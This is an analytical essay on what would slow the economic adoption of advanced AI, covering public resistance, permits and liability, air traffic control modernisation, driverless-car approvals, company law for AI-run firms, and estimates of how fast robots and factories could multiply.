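Faster adoption could also make people resist more. If 3 percent of an industry's workers retire each year, a technology can remove 3 percent of its jobs a year without anyone being dismissed. If it removes 30 percent in one year, the industry has to dismiss nine people for every one who retires. The dismissed workers, and colleagues who expect to be next, then have a reason to strike, protest and vote against the technology.

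Opposition to data centres has grown along with construction. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The pace of building may be one cause, but electricity prices were also rising. However, Data Center Watch counted fewer blocked and delayed projects in the second quarter than in the first.

Rapid deployment can also leave opponents too little time to organise. A software update can reach millions of users overnight, and many voters may depend on it before a campaign against it forms. A data centre takes months to plan and longer to build, so residents know about it well before it opens. Resistance is therefore likely to delay ports, power lines and warehouses more than office work, unless office job losses come fast enough to turn the people affected into a political majority.

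## Permission, liability and legal authority

Public opposition can delay a technology for much longer when it leads to a law, because somebody then has to change that law. But legislators wrote most formal rules for other reasons, such as keeping medicines safe or stopping officials from wasting money. A firm that wants to use AI may need a permit, a licensed person's signature or the approval of its own lawyers.

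Somebody has to prepare the case for each of these, and somebody entitled to decide then has to consider it. If the decision-maker asks for changes, both steps happen again:

time = number of rounds × (time to prepare + time to decide)

Suppose a firm takes six months to prepare each version of an application, and the regulator takes six months to consider each one and approves the second. The firm waits 24 months. If AI prepares each version in a day, the wait falls to about 12 months, and if the first version also answers all the regulator's questions, it falls to about six. The regulator's staff could use AI to read the application, but the remaining six months would shrink much further only if the regulator let AI decide or the rules changed.

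### Where formal delays come from

| Source of delay | Work that AI can shorten | Waiting that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission, as for a drug or a reactor | Writing the application and answering questions | The regulator's decision and any fixed period for public comment |
| Liability after harm | Estimating risks and collecting safety records | Insurers' consent and the first court rulings |
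| Professional licences | Drafting the reserved work | A licensed person's review and signature |
| Public procurement | Specifications, cost estimates and bids | Budget votes, contract awards and appeals by losing bidders |
| Technical standards | Drafting and testing the text | Negotiations and votes among members |
| A company's own reviews | Security checks and comparison of contracts | Committee meetings and executives' approval |

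The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to bring a standard from proposal to publication. Only 20 weeks of that is fixed voting time, with 12 weeks for members to vote on the draft and eight for the final text. Most of the rest is drafting and negotiation. AI could shorten the drafting, but rival manufacturers would still have to agree on whose design becomes the standard.

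Under liability rules, a firm can start at once and pay for any harm later, so liability delays adoption mainly through uncertainty about how much harm will occur and who will pay for it. Suppose an AI system saves $20 per case and does $100,000 of harm once in 10,000 cases. The harm costs $10 per case on average, so the system is worth using. But an insurer that can't rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 might charge $100 per case, and the firm would wait for better evidence. Many copies of the AI could collect that evidence quickly, but a court may take years to decide whether the developer or the user has to pay. A developer can end the uncertainty about who pays by accepting liability, as Volvo promised in 2015 to do for its self-driving cars.

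When the law reserves a task for a licensed person, AI can do the work, but that person is still responsible for it. If an engineer needs 20 hours to design a small bridge and two hours to check an AI's design, AI can raise the engineer's output at most tenfold, however fast it works. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as overlapping safeguards of this kind in medicine. Most American doctors in a survey it cites used AI, often to transcribe dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Those doctors had much weaker models than today's, so the survey cannot show how much of their restraint came from the rules.

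Company reviews are the easiest formal delay to shorten, because the company can change most of them without asking anyone. If five departments each take two weeks to review a purchase, the reviews take ten weeks one after another but only two if done at the same time. An AI-run firm could finish them in minutes. But outsiders require some reviews. European data protection law requires a company to assess the risks before it processes personal data in a way likely to endanger people's rights, and large customers may insist on auditing a supplier. The large companies in Amodei's Claude Code example face both kinds of review.

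### Replacing the air traffic control system

Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control as their example of an institution stuck with old technology. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it in the United States. *Air Traffic Control* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the FAA considered 105 of its 138 systems unsustainable or potentially so. Forty of the 105 were more than 30 years old, and six of those were more than 60.

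An FAA investment goes through six phases, each ending with a decision on whether to continue. GAO examined 11 investments that needed a baseline, an approved set of targets for cost, schedule and performance. Setting the baseline took an average of four years and seven months, and the FAA expected to take 12 years and eight months in all to put the equipment into use.

AI could do much of the early work. But even if analysis and paperwork made up four-fifths of the time before the baseline, and AI nearly eliminated that time, the average project would still take nine years. The long process also did not guarantee careful decisions. In three investments GAO studied closely, the FAA's oversight council let work proceed after reviewing only some of the required documents.

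The FAA's trouble finding staff who knew how to maintain 62 of the 105 systems has also been part of the problem. AI could supply that knowledge, which might also let the FAA postpone replacing those systems.

The FAA has been trying to modernise air traffic control since the 1980s. By the end of 2024, the programme it started in 2003 had delivered only about 16 percent of its expected benefits, according to Reuters' *US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling* (2025). Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push* reports that the FAA cancelled one part of the programme, a new voice system for controllers, and that the cancellation delayed upgrades controllers needed by a decade or more.

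The latest attempt shows that the government can shorten these delays when it wants to. After near collisions at several airports, the Secretary of Transportation announced a new system in May 2025, and Congress provided $12.5 billion in July. The FAA then sped up its purchasing to meet a deadline at the end of 2028, according to its *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* (2025). It now plans to replace its voice radios nine years earlier than previously planned. By May 2026 it had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines with optical fibre, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026).

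Some of the remaining problems involve work that AI could do well. The first phase has 11,389 separate project schedules, and because nobody has combined them, different projects plan to install equipment at the same sites without coordinating. The FAA also could not show auditors the analysis behind its cost estimates. It has begun to buy AI for other purposes. *FAA awards software and AI contract as part of air traffic control* (Graham, 2026) describes a June contract for software at the centre that manages traffic nationwide.

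AI could combine the schedules in an afternoon, but Congress would still have to approve the funding. The second phase, which would replace the software that tracks aircraft, needs about $10.2 billion and has no start date. Fischer, Inman and colleagues (2026) report in *The BNATCS State of Play* that officials had called the first $12.5 billion a "down payment" and were still lobbying Congress in April. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* that by August officials were considering a smaller role for Peraton, the company in charge of fitting the new systems together, eight months after giving it a $1.5 billion contract.

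Other delays would remain even if every official agreed at once. Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* attributes the delay in replacing radars to supply problems, tariffs and damaged units. Only 1.6 percent of the installations were complete.

### Driverless cars

Engineers showed that cars could drive themselves long before the public could ride in one.

| Date | Step |
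|---|---|
| 2005 | Five vehicles without drivers finish a desert race organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that later becomes Waymo |
| 2015 | A blind man rides alone in one of Google's cars in Austin, Texas |
| 2017 | Waymo begins testing near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
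| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour |

Arizona required little formal permission, so most of the 15 years between the race and the Phoenix service went into making the cars work. Service in San Francisco started almost three years after Phoenix. California required separate permits for testing and for paid service, and Waymo waited about eight months for the last permit. San Francisco's steep and crowded streets are also harder to drive on, which explains part of the rest of the gap.

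Technical standards were another, smaller obstacle. Federal vehicle rules were written for human drivers, so they required mirrors and a windscreen. Nuro, which built small delivery vehicles with no seats, had to request an exemption, which it received in 2020.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. California approved Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, on the same day as Waymo in August 2023. A series of incidents led Cruise to stop all its driverless services that October, and its chief executive resigned a month later.

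Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In some cities, only selected users could book rides at first. On 14 October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now book one (*From the road*, 2026). Tesla runs cars without a supervisor in Texas and Florida but keeps one on board in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Chinese company WeRide has driverless permits in nine countries.

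Driverless taxis are still far from wide use. Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), or about one a day for every 760 residents. A lack of permission no longer explains the low share in San Francisco, where the service has been legal for three years. The number of cars, the price and people's habits must account for most of it. Nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars drove in the state carried no passenger, which makes each ride more expensive.

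In other cities, permission is clearly the obstacle, because the same cars already carry passengers elsewhere:

- New York City remained closed to Waymo in June 2026 because the mayor, the taxi industry and unions opposed it, according to Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*.
- Massachusetts' governor dropped a proposal to legalise driverless ride services after a union of more than 70,000 app drivers objected, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*.
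- Some members of Minneapolis' council want a human monitor in the driver's seat, citing safety and the loss of drivers' jobs, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026).
- A bill in Washington, DC, would limit each operator to 200 vehicles and let officials decide how many cars one remote operator may oversee. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, notes that the council had already heard from more than 80 people and organisations in a ten-hour hearing.

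The Minneapolis and Washington proposals would allow driverless cars but remove much of their advantage. The monitors in Minneapolis would have to earn at least a minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). If a monitor cost $18 an hour and the car made two trips an hour, each trip would cost $9 more, however good the software became. In Washington, a city of about 700,000 people, 200 cars could provide about 26,000 rides a week at the rate Waymo's national fleet achieved in June.

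Advanced AI could have shortened the years of engineering before the Phoenix service. It would have less effect on a council's vote, although a cheaper service with a longer safety record would give supporters a stronger case.

### What the law requires of an AI-run firm

An AI system cannot own property, sign a lease in its own name or be sued, because the law does not treat it as a person. A company can do all three. An AI-run firm therefore needs a company to act for, and company law usually requires some people:

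- Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, and Britain requires at least one human director.
- Banks generally have to identify the people who own or control a company before they open its account.
- Somebody has to answer for the harm the firm does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

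A new firm can meet these requirements within a few days. Founders can register a company, appoint themselves directors and give an AI system authority over daily business. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it.

The longer delay comes from directors who take their legal duties seriously. A director who may be held responsible for a bad decision has a reason to check the AI's work, which slows the firm down. One director could sit on the boards of a thousand AI-run firms and approve everything, but would risk being held liable in court for failing to oversee them.

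The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way to run a limited liability company (LLC) without people. An LLC's founders can write most of its internal rules, so a founder could commit the company to following an AI system's decisions and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, so Bayern also suggests having two such companies own each other. A court might refuse to recognise either arrangement. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed a more modest arrangement, in which an LLC shares its management with software that runs on a blockchain.

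Legislators could also make AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission did not propose it. Personhood would let an AI sign documents and be sued, but a victim would gain nothing from suing an AI with no money. Governments could deal with that problem more directly by requiring ordinary companies to carry insurance, without creating a new kind of legal person.

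### Would competition wear down the rules?

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep some of this delay because it gives people a chance to influence effects that nobody can predict. A year of testing is useful if it reveals a dangerous fault. But AI could remove the time that applications spend waiting to be read, which has no such benefit, without weakening the tests. Their argument for keeping limits therefore does not justify all of the present delay.

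The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI can take over the deciding. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue against the idea that artificial general intelligence will dissolve slow institutions. Their reasoning has three parts:

1. Officials often have to choose between goals that have no common measure. An American job-creation agency in the first half of the twentieth century had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and no calculation could settle how much of one was worth how much of the other.
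2. Statistical models do well on average by accepting worse results in unusual cases. An official who meets a strange case can use it to understand a rule better, while a model may confidently apply the old pattern.
3. People inside an institution have interests of their own. If a ministry judged its officials by AI-written reports, the officials would learn to influence what the AI read.

They still expect AI to speed up some official work, such as translating between the vocabularies of the armed services, and perhaps to automate some of it completely.

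Conflicting goals would not necessarily slow an AI's decisions. Human officials weigh safety against cost without a formula, and an AI with legal authority could choose a balance in a minute. Getting people to accept the choice would take longer, and those who lost would have good reason to contest a decision made by something they could not vote out. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) puts more weight on this, attributing slow adoption partly to political struggle over who benefits. The objection about unusual cases depends on AI's limits, which Farrell and Shalizi expect to persist in any descendant of current systems. It would not apply to an AI that handled such cases as well as an experienced official.

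Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, expects rules to slow AI without stopping it, because at least one government would allow it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, since it could manufacture its own robot workers. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighbouring one. If the United States banned them, China could gain a far larger industrial base, and if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country too.

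At that speed, if two equal countries began three years apart, the later one would have an eighth of the other's output. But the pressure to relax a restrictive rule would build slowly. In Binder's own model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, because almost no automated factories exist at the start. Voters could keep the rule through those years without seeing much difference.

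Governments can move fast when waiting is obviously harmful. The American drug regulator normally aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. In December 2020 it authorised the first Covid vaccine three weeks after the company applied, under an emergency procedure that required less evidence than full approval. This supports Binder's view that governments relax rules under pressure, and also shows that much of the usual wait is not spent reading the application.

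Rivalry affects some activities more than others. A factory can move to a state that welcomes it and sell its goods everywhere, but a taxi company has to operate where its passengers are. New York has stayed closed to Waymo while other cities opened, and the companies that lost business there could not recover it by operating elsewhere. Profit can also strengthen a rule, because the firms and workers protected by the rule will spend money to keep it. Farrell and Shalizi expect established firms to use AI to defend their positions. A national law could override a city's ban, but the same groups would lobby against it.

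Air traffic control faces the least competitive pressure. Airlines cannot hire another country to guide planes through American airspace, so the pressure to modernise has come mainly from equipment failures and near collisions.

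## Building, making and testing

Once a firm has a permit for a factory, it still has to pour the foundations, install the machines and get them working together. An AI accountant needs only computing power, so it avoids nearly all of this work. For a new battery or medicine, the delay also depends on how fast people or robots can build and test things.

### What intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, compared intelligence to the pilots of an air force. More pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes, and more intelligence is of little use when something else is scarce. Amodei listed five things that could be scarce or get in the way:

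- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even very powerful AI to predict much further ahead than today's computers can.
- People impose constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
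- Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time as AI helps people find ways around them. For example, a test on cells in a dish might replace one on live animals. The essay does not estimate how fast factories could multiply, but two later studies do.

### AI directing human workers

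Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could raise physical output a great deal before it had many robots. Manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch the work, correct mistakes as they happened and plan the whole factory. The two researchers multiply three gains:

| Source of the gain | Reasoning | Increase in output |
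|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | About 2 times |
| Better-run firms | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average | About 3 times |
| More manual workers | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to physical work | About 2 times |

The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

The estimated 200 percent gain from better-run firms is probably too high. Binder, in the third part of the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), reports that an American plant more productive than 90 percent of plants in its industry makes only about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Differences in management, research, computing and education, which AI could plausibly remove, explain about a third of the spread between plants. This suggests a gain of 10 to 20 percent. Good firms also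 tend to employ good workers, so the first two gains may overlap.

Doubling the manual workforce would be difficult too. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many office workers might prefer unemployment benefits to a factory job. If better management added 15 percent and the manual workforce grew by 20 percent, output would rise about 2.8 times instead of tenfold. Even that would require more materials, because a car plant with better workers still needs steel for every car.

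This stage could still start quickly. It needs little new equipment beyond phones and sensors, so its speed would depend mostly on whether workers agreed to let AI watch and direct them.

### Two calculations of how fast robots could multiply

People can work only so efficiently, so further growth would require robots that make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long it would take the number of robots to double, assuming today's machines and plentiful AI to control them.

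They first compare the value of factories' equipment with what the factories make in a year:

doubling time = value of equipment / value added per year

In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings to add $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, producing equipment and buildings of the same value would take about 2.1 years. Slow construction and the cost of human labour would lengthen that time, while running factories day and night would shorten it. The researchers expect better management by AI to cut it by a further factor of two to four, so they estimate about a year or less.

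They also calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, for two reasons. A robot's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner normally spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, each robot's price would have to cover about ten times as much of that cost. Builders would also have to finish new factories in weeks instead of one to two years. Both problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years, which raises the estimate to one to two years. Removing the salaries of engineers and managers, which are perhaps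 half the cost of a robot, lowers the estimate back to about a year or less.

The researchers call their note rough and trust the first calculation more. But that calculation treats all manufacturing as if it could make machinery, although much of it makes food, medicines and other consumer goods. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, so doubling it in one year would be six times as fast.

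### Input-output analysis with two industries

Binder's estimate includes the suppliers. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed American tables are for 2017 and cover 402 industries. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

A small economy with two industries shows how the method works. A machine in a steel mill makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a workshop makes two new machines a year and uses 10 tonnes of steel for each. Robots do all the work, nothing wears out, and new machines start work the following year.

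Suppose the economy has 100 machines. If 50 are in steel mills, they make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the 100 new machines that the other 50, in workshops, can make. The economy then has 200 machines, and if it keeps dividing them equally, it doubles every year. Any other division would leave either steel unused or workshops idle. If poorer ore halved the steel from each machine, two-thirds of the machines would have to make steel, and the economy would grow by 67 percent a year.

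For many industries, the same balance has to hold for every good:

output = amount used as an ingredient + amount replacing worn-out equipment + g × stock that all industries need

Here g is the growth rate. Binder finds the largest g that all industries can sustain at once if they reinvest everything, a problem the mathematician John von Neumann solved. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 of the industries and adds complications one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times.

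| The calculation also allows for | Doubling time if factories run as much as today | Doubling time if factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with all labour free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
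| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect, because finished factories keep producing while builders work on new ones. If new machines in the two-industry economy took two years to start work instead of one, the number of machines in successive years would be 100, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 800. The number would double about every 17 months, only five months longer than with a one-year wait.

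### Why the first doubling takes longer

These doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry, but today's economy mainly makes consumer goods and services. Suppose 90 of the 100 machines in the example make things people need, and only 10 make steel and machines. Those 10 become 20, 40, 80 and 160. The total number of machines takes about three and a half years to reach 200, but only another year and a half to reach 400.

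The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds the same pattern in the American data. Machinery and metals output doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of either now. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment. Their first doubling takes 4.3 years if factories run as much as they do today, and 2.4 years if they run around the clock. Realistic construction delays raise the 2.4 years to about four. Binder expects electricity generation to double again two years after that.

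The model assumes that a planner chooses the best investments from the first day, but real investors would need time to see the opportunity and agree on contracts. Even if people consumed most output and invested only 30 percent, and construction delays averaged a year, utilities would still double within seven years.

Binder's analysis, discussed in the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), estimates a maximum growth rate. As someone who reposted the interview commented, the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, so the result does not depend on Binder's method alone. It does depend on several assumptions about robots, haste, automation and supplies.

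### Whether capable robots would follow

Binder assumes that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Such an AI would already have to understand space and movement well enough to do mechanical engineering and animation. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something competent controls them. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks.

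The argument is good on control but barely addresses how soon the robots would exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The tightest limit on production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints. Current world output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, though better software has let some robots do precise work with simple grippers.

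One estimate is that if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The estimate assumes that people run the factories, so AI might do better. But even 10 million robots, each working the hours of four people, would replace only 40 million workers, and billions of people do physical work. So people would still do most physical work for several years after capable robots appeared.

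### The price of haste

Building fast usually costs more, and neither estimate measures how much more. Wartime production is the best evidence of what happens when money hardly matters. The table gives Denain and Rivière's yearly growth figures as doubling times.

| Product | Doubling time before the shock | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 37 months | 8 months |
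| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 30 months | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | Almost no growth | 5 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | Almost no growth | 16 months |

Several of these doubling times are as short as the ones Davidson, Hadshar and Binder predict for the whole economy. But the wartime planners were expanding a few products at the expense of others, as when car factories switched to making military vehicles. An economy trying to double everything at once has no spare factories to convert. The same objection applies to solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which Davidson and Hadshar cite because their numbers have doubled about every two years.

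Rapid building in one industry can also delay projects in others. Binder expects investors in robot factories to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. A town that wanted to replace its water pipes might then have to wait longer than it would today.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI and robots could do 95 percent of the work, people would still have to do the other 5 percent. Binder argues that this would do little to limit production for a long time, because workers freed from the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. With 20 times as many people doing those tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. If a fifth of the work could not be automated, production could grow only fivefold.

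The economists Jones and Tonetti are more cautious. They apply to the whole economy the weakest-member logic that Cowen applies to teams. In their model, total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. The two positions are compatible for the first few doublings if workers can move between jobs, but they conflict when the missing skill takes years to learn. An unemployed lawyer could soon learn to carry parts between machines, but could not quickly replace one of the few specialists who polish mirrors for chip-making equipment. A few such tasks could therefore slow the start of the expansion as well as limit its eventual size.

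### Materials, energy and chips

Growth on this scale would need far more metal, but mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so it can become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy. Copper is among the harder cases. The version of *The AI Industrial Explosion* with readers' comments estimates that doubling the economy would reduce the copper content of the poorest ore in use from about 0.5 to 0.37 percent, so miners would have to process about a third more rock per tonne of copper. Manufacturers could replace much of the copper in cables and motors with aluminium, which is plentiful.

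Physical projects can take a long time whatever they cost. A new copper mine, for example, often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. AI could shorten the surveys and planning, but somebody still has to drill, dig and build a processing plant.

Energy would slow growth more than metals would. With current methods, building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the recoverable oil. In Binder's model, factories that run around the clock double in 0.9 years on fossil fuels, 1.4 years on nuclear power and 1.5 years on solar power with four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader's objection that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, so the solar estimate is too optimistic.

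Advanced chips also came up in the same reader discussion as a possible bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed, and that manufacturers could compensate for long construction times by building more plants at once, but had not studied chips separately. Whether chips would be a bottleneck depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to replace a person. Binder's central estimate is that one server could replace more than a hundred workers, but plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. At one server per 130 workers, replacing a billion workers would take about 8 million servers. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing power, it would take nearly 800 million, and chip production might then limit the pace of everything else.

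### Chip plants, data centres and wartime ships

Chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, needs two to three years to build one and one to two more years to bring it to full output. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, says there are "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki. TSMC planned to invest more than $50 billion in 2026, but TrendForce reports that Wei expected this to add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027.

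A chip plant is slow to reach full output partly because engineers have to learn how to avoid defects. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in production, so five rounds of changes would take 15 months if engineers waited for finished chips after each round. They can shorten this by inspecting chips partway through and testing several changes at once. TSMC can also expand faster by altering plants it already has. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* describes how the company is converting equipment used for an older generation of chips so that it can make newer ones.

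Data centres take less time to build. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks construction through satellite images and permits. The largest American sites take between just over one year and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI notes that some of these dates are projections. Data centres can also start operating before they reach full size, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

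In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first large data centre, Colossus, in 122 days after hearing that it would take 24 months. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites xAI's own account, notes that the company used a former Electrolux factory. This saved the time needed to construct a building, but xAI could not do the same every time if data centres had to multiply a hundredfold.

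Wartime cargo ships show how much time better organisation can save. In 1941, American yards took about eight months to build a Liberty ship. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, and in November 1942 one yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel. The yards welded hulls instead of riveting them, built the same design hundreds of times, and made large sections in advance. Building so quickly also caused many hulls to crack and a few ships to break in two. Today, a large ship's hull takes about a year to build.

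Location makes a similar difference for factories. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while comparable projects outside China usually take two years or more. Concrete takes as long to set in China as elsewhere, so most of the difference must come from permits, labour, suppliers and organisation.

### Which physical delays could shrink

Equipment buyers spend much of their wait in a queue. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* separates the time spent making a product from the time customers spend queueing, and lists several processes that chemistry or biology slows down.

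| What takes time | Typical time now | Main cause | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of a large power transformer | Years, of which about 3 months is manufacture | Too few factories | Investment in more factories |
| A car factory outside China | 2 years or more | Permits, labour and organisation | Day-and-night work, prefabricated parts |
| An advanced chip | About 90 days | Hundreds of steps in sequence | Faster machines, less waiting between steps |
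| Hardening of precast concrete | About 2 weeks | Chemistry | A different material, or parts made in advance |
| Cells that produce a biological drug | 30 to 60 days | Growth of the cells | A different way of making the drug |

Money and robot labour could remove most of the queues, though manufacturers would first have to build the extra factories. Concrete needs a minimum time to harden, but such limits apply only to the method in use, and a designer can use steel instead or order precast concrete parts while others prepare the site. Binder assumes that AI could shorten most production cycles by two-thirds, but those in farming and forestry by only a fifth.

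The one-year doubling time could also be shorter. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, though both are far more complicated than a lathe. Industry is slower partly because labour is expensive. Binder points out that a 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, so the older design would be better if robots made labour cheap. Binder estimates that combining older methods with other changes could cut the doubling time to four to eight months without any new inventions. The lower end of that range is partly based on an AI model's guesses, not measurements, of how much lighter each kind of equipment could be.

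### Experiments and living things

Biology has some of the longest unavoidable waits. An experiment on cells can take days or weeks, one on animals takes months, and one on people often takes years. Amodei nevertheless expects AI to speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. This is possible only if experiments that must be done one after another take up at most a tenth of current research time.

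Amodei's evidence is that scientists often make discoveries later than they could have. They had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took about 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could work on them at the same time. Such delays are good evidence that ideas are scarce, though the evidence comes from successes that look obvious in hindsight. Amodei doubts that even powerful AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

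Better drugs would also make clinical trials shorter. The number of patients a trial needs in each group is roughly:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average recovery rate in the two groups and d is the difference between them. If a drug raises recovery from 50 to 55 percent, the trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group, compared with about 21 if it raises recovery to 90 percent. A hospital network that enrols 100 patients a month would need 32 months to fill the first trial and less than two weeks for the second. But if doctors can judge recovery only after a year, both trials would take another year after the last patient enrols. A trial of 42 people would also miss most rare side effects, so doctors would have to keep watching for them after the drug went on sale.

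Simulation could replace some experiments. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that faster experiments would provide the data for a "virtual cell", a computer model on which scientists could test ideas. But those experiments have to come first, and a model of a cell would not show how a whole person responds over many years.

Ageing is the extreme case, because a trial that measured whether people lived longer could take decades. Amodei hopes for a biomarker, something doctors can measure in the body within months that reliably predicts how long a person will live. Researchers could look for one in stored blood samples from people who have since died. But they could not be sure that improving the biomarker with a drug also lengthened life until some of the people who took the drug had grown old.

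## How much of the total delay would remain

A new technology usually goes through several delays before most people can use it. How much time advanced AI would save depends on how long each delay is and whether the delays overlap.

### Adding up the delays

Suppose a new industrial process takes 12 years to go from invention to wide use, and each step starts when the one before it ends. The table shows how many years each step takes as AI speeds up more of the steps.

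| Step | Without AI | Learning and reorganisation ten times as fast | Construction also twice as fast | Acceptance and permits also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reorganisation | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Acceptance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Construction | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Permits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7.5 | 6 | 4 |

The total delay is the sum of the steps' lengths, each divided by its speed-up. If learning and reorganisation took no time, the other three steps would still take seven years, so AI that sped up only learning and reorganisation could not make the whole process twice as fast. Doubling the speed of the other three steps would save 3.5 years, only a year less than the 4.5 years saved by making the first two ten times as fast.

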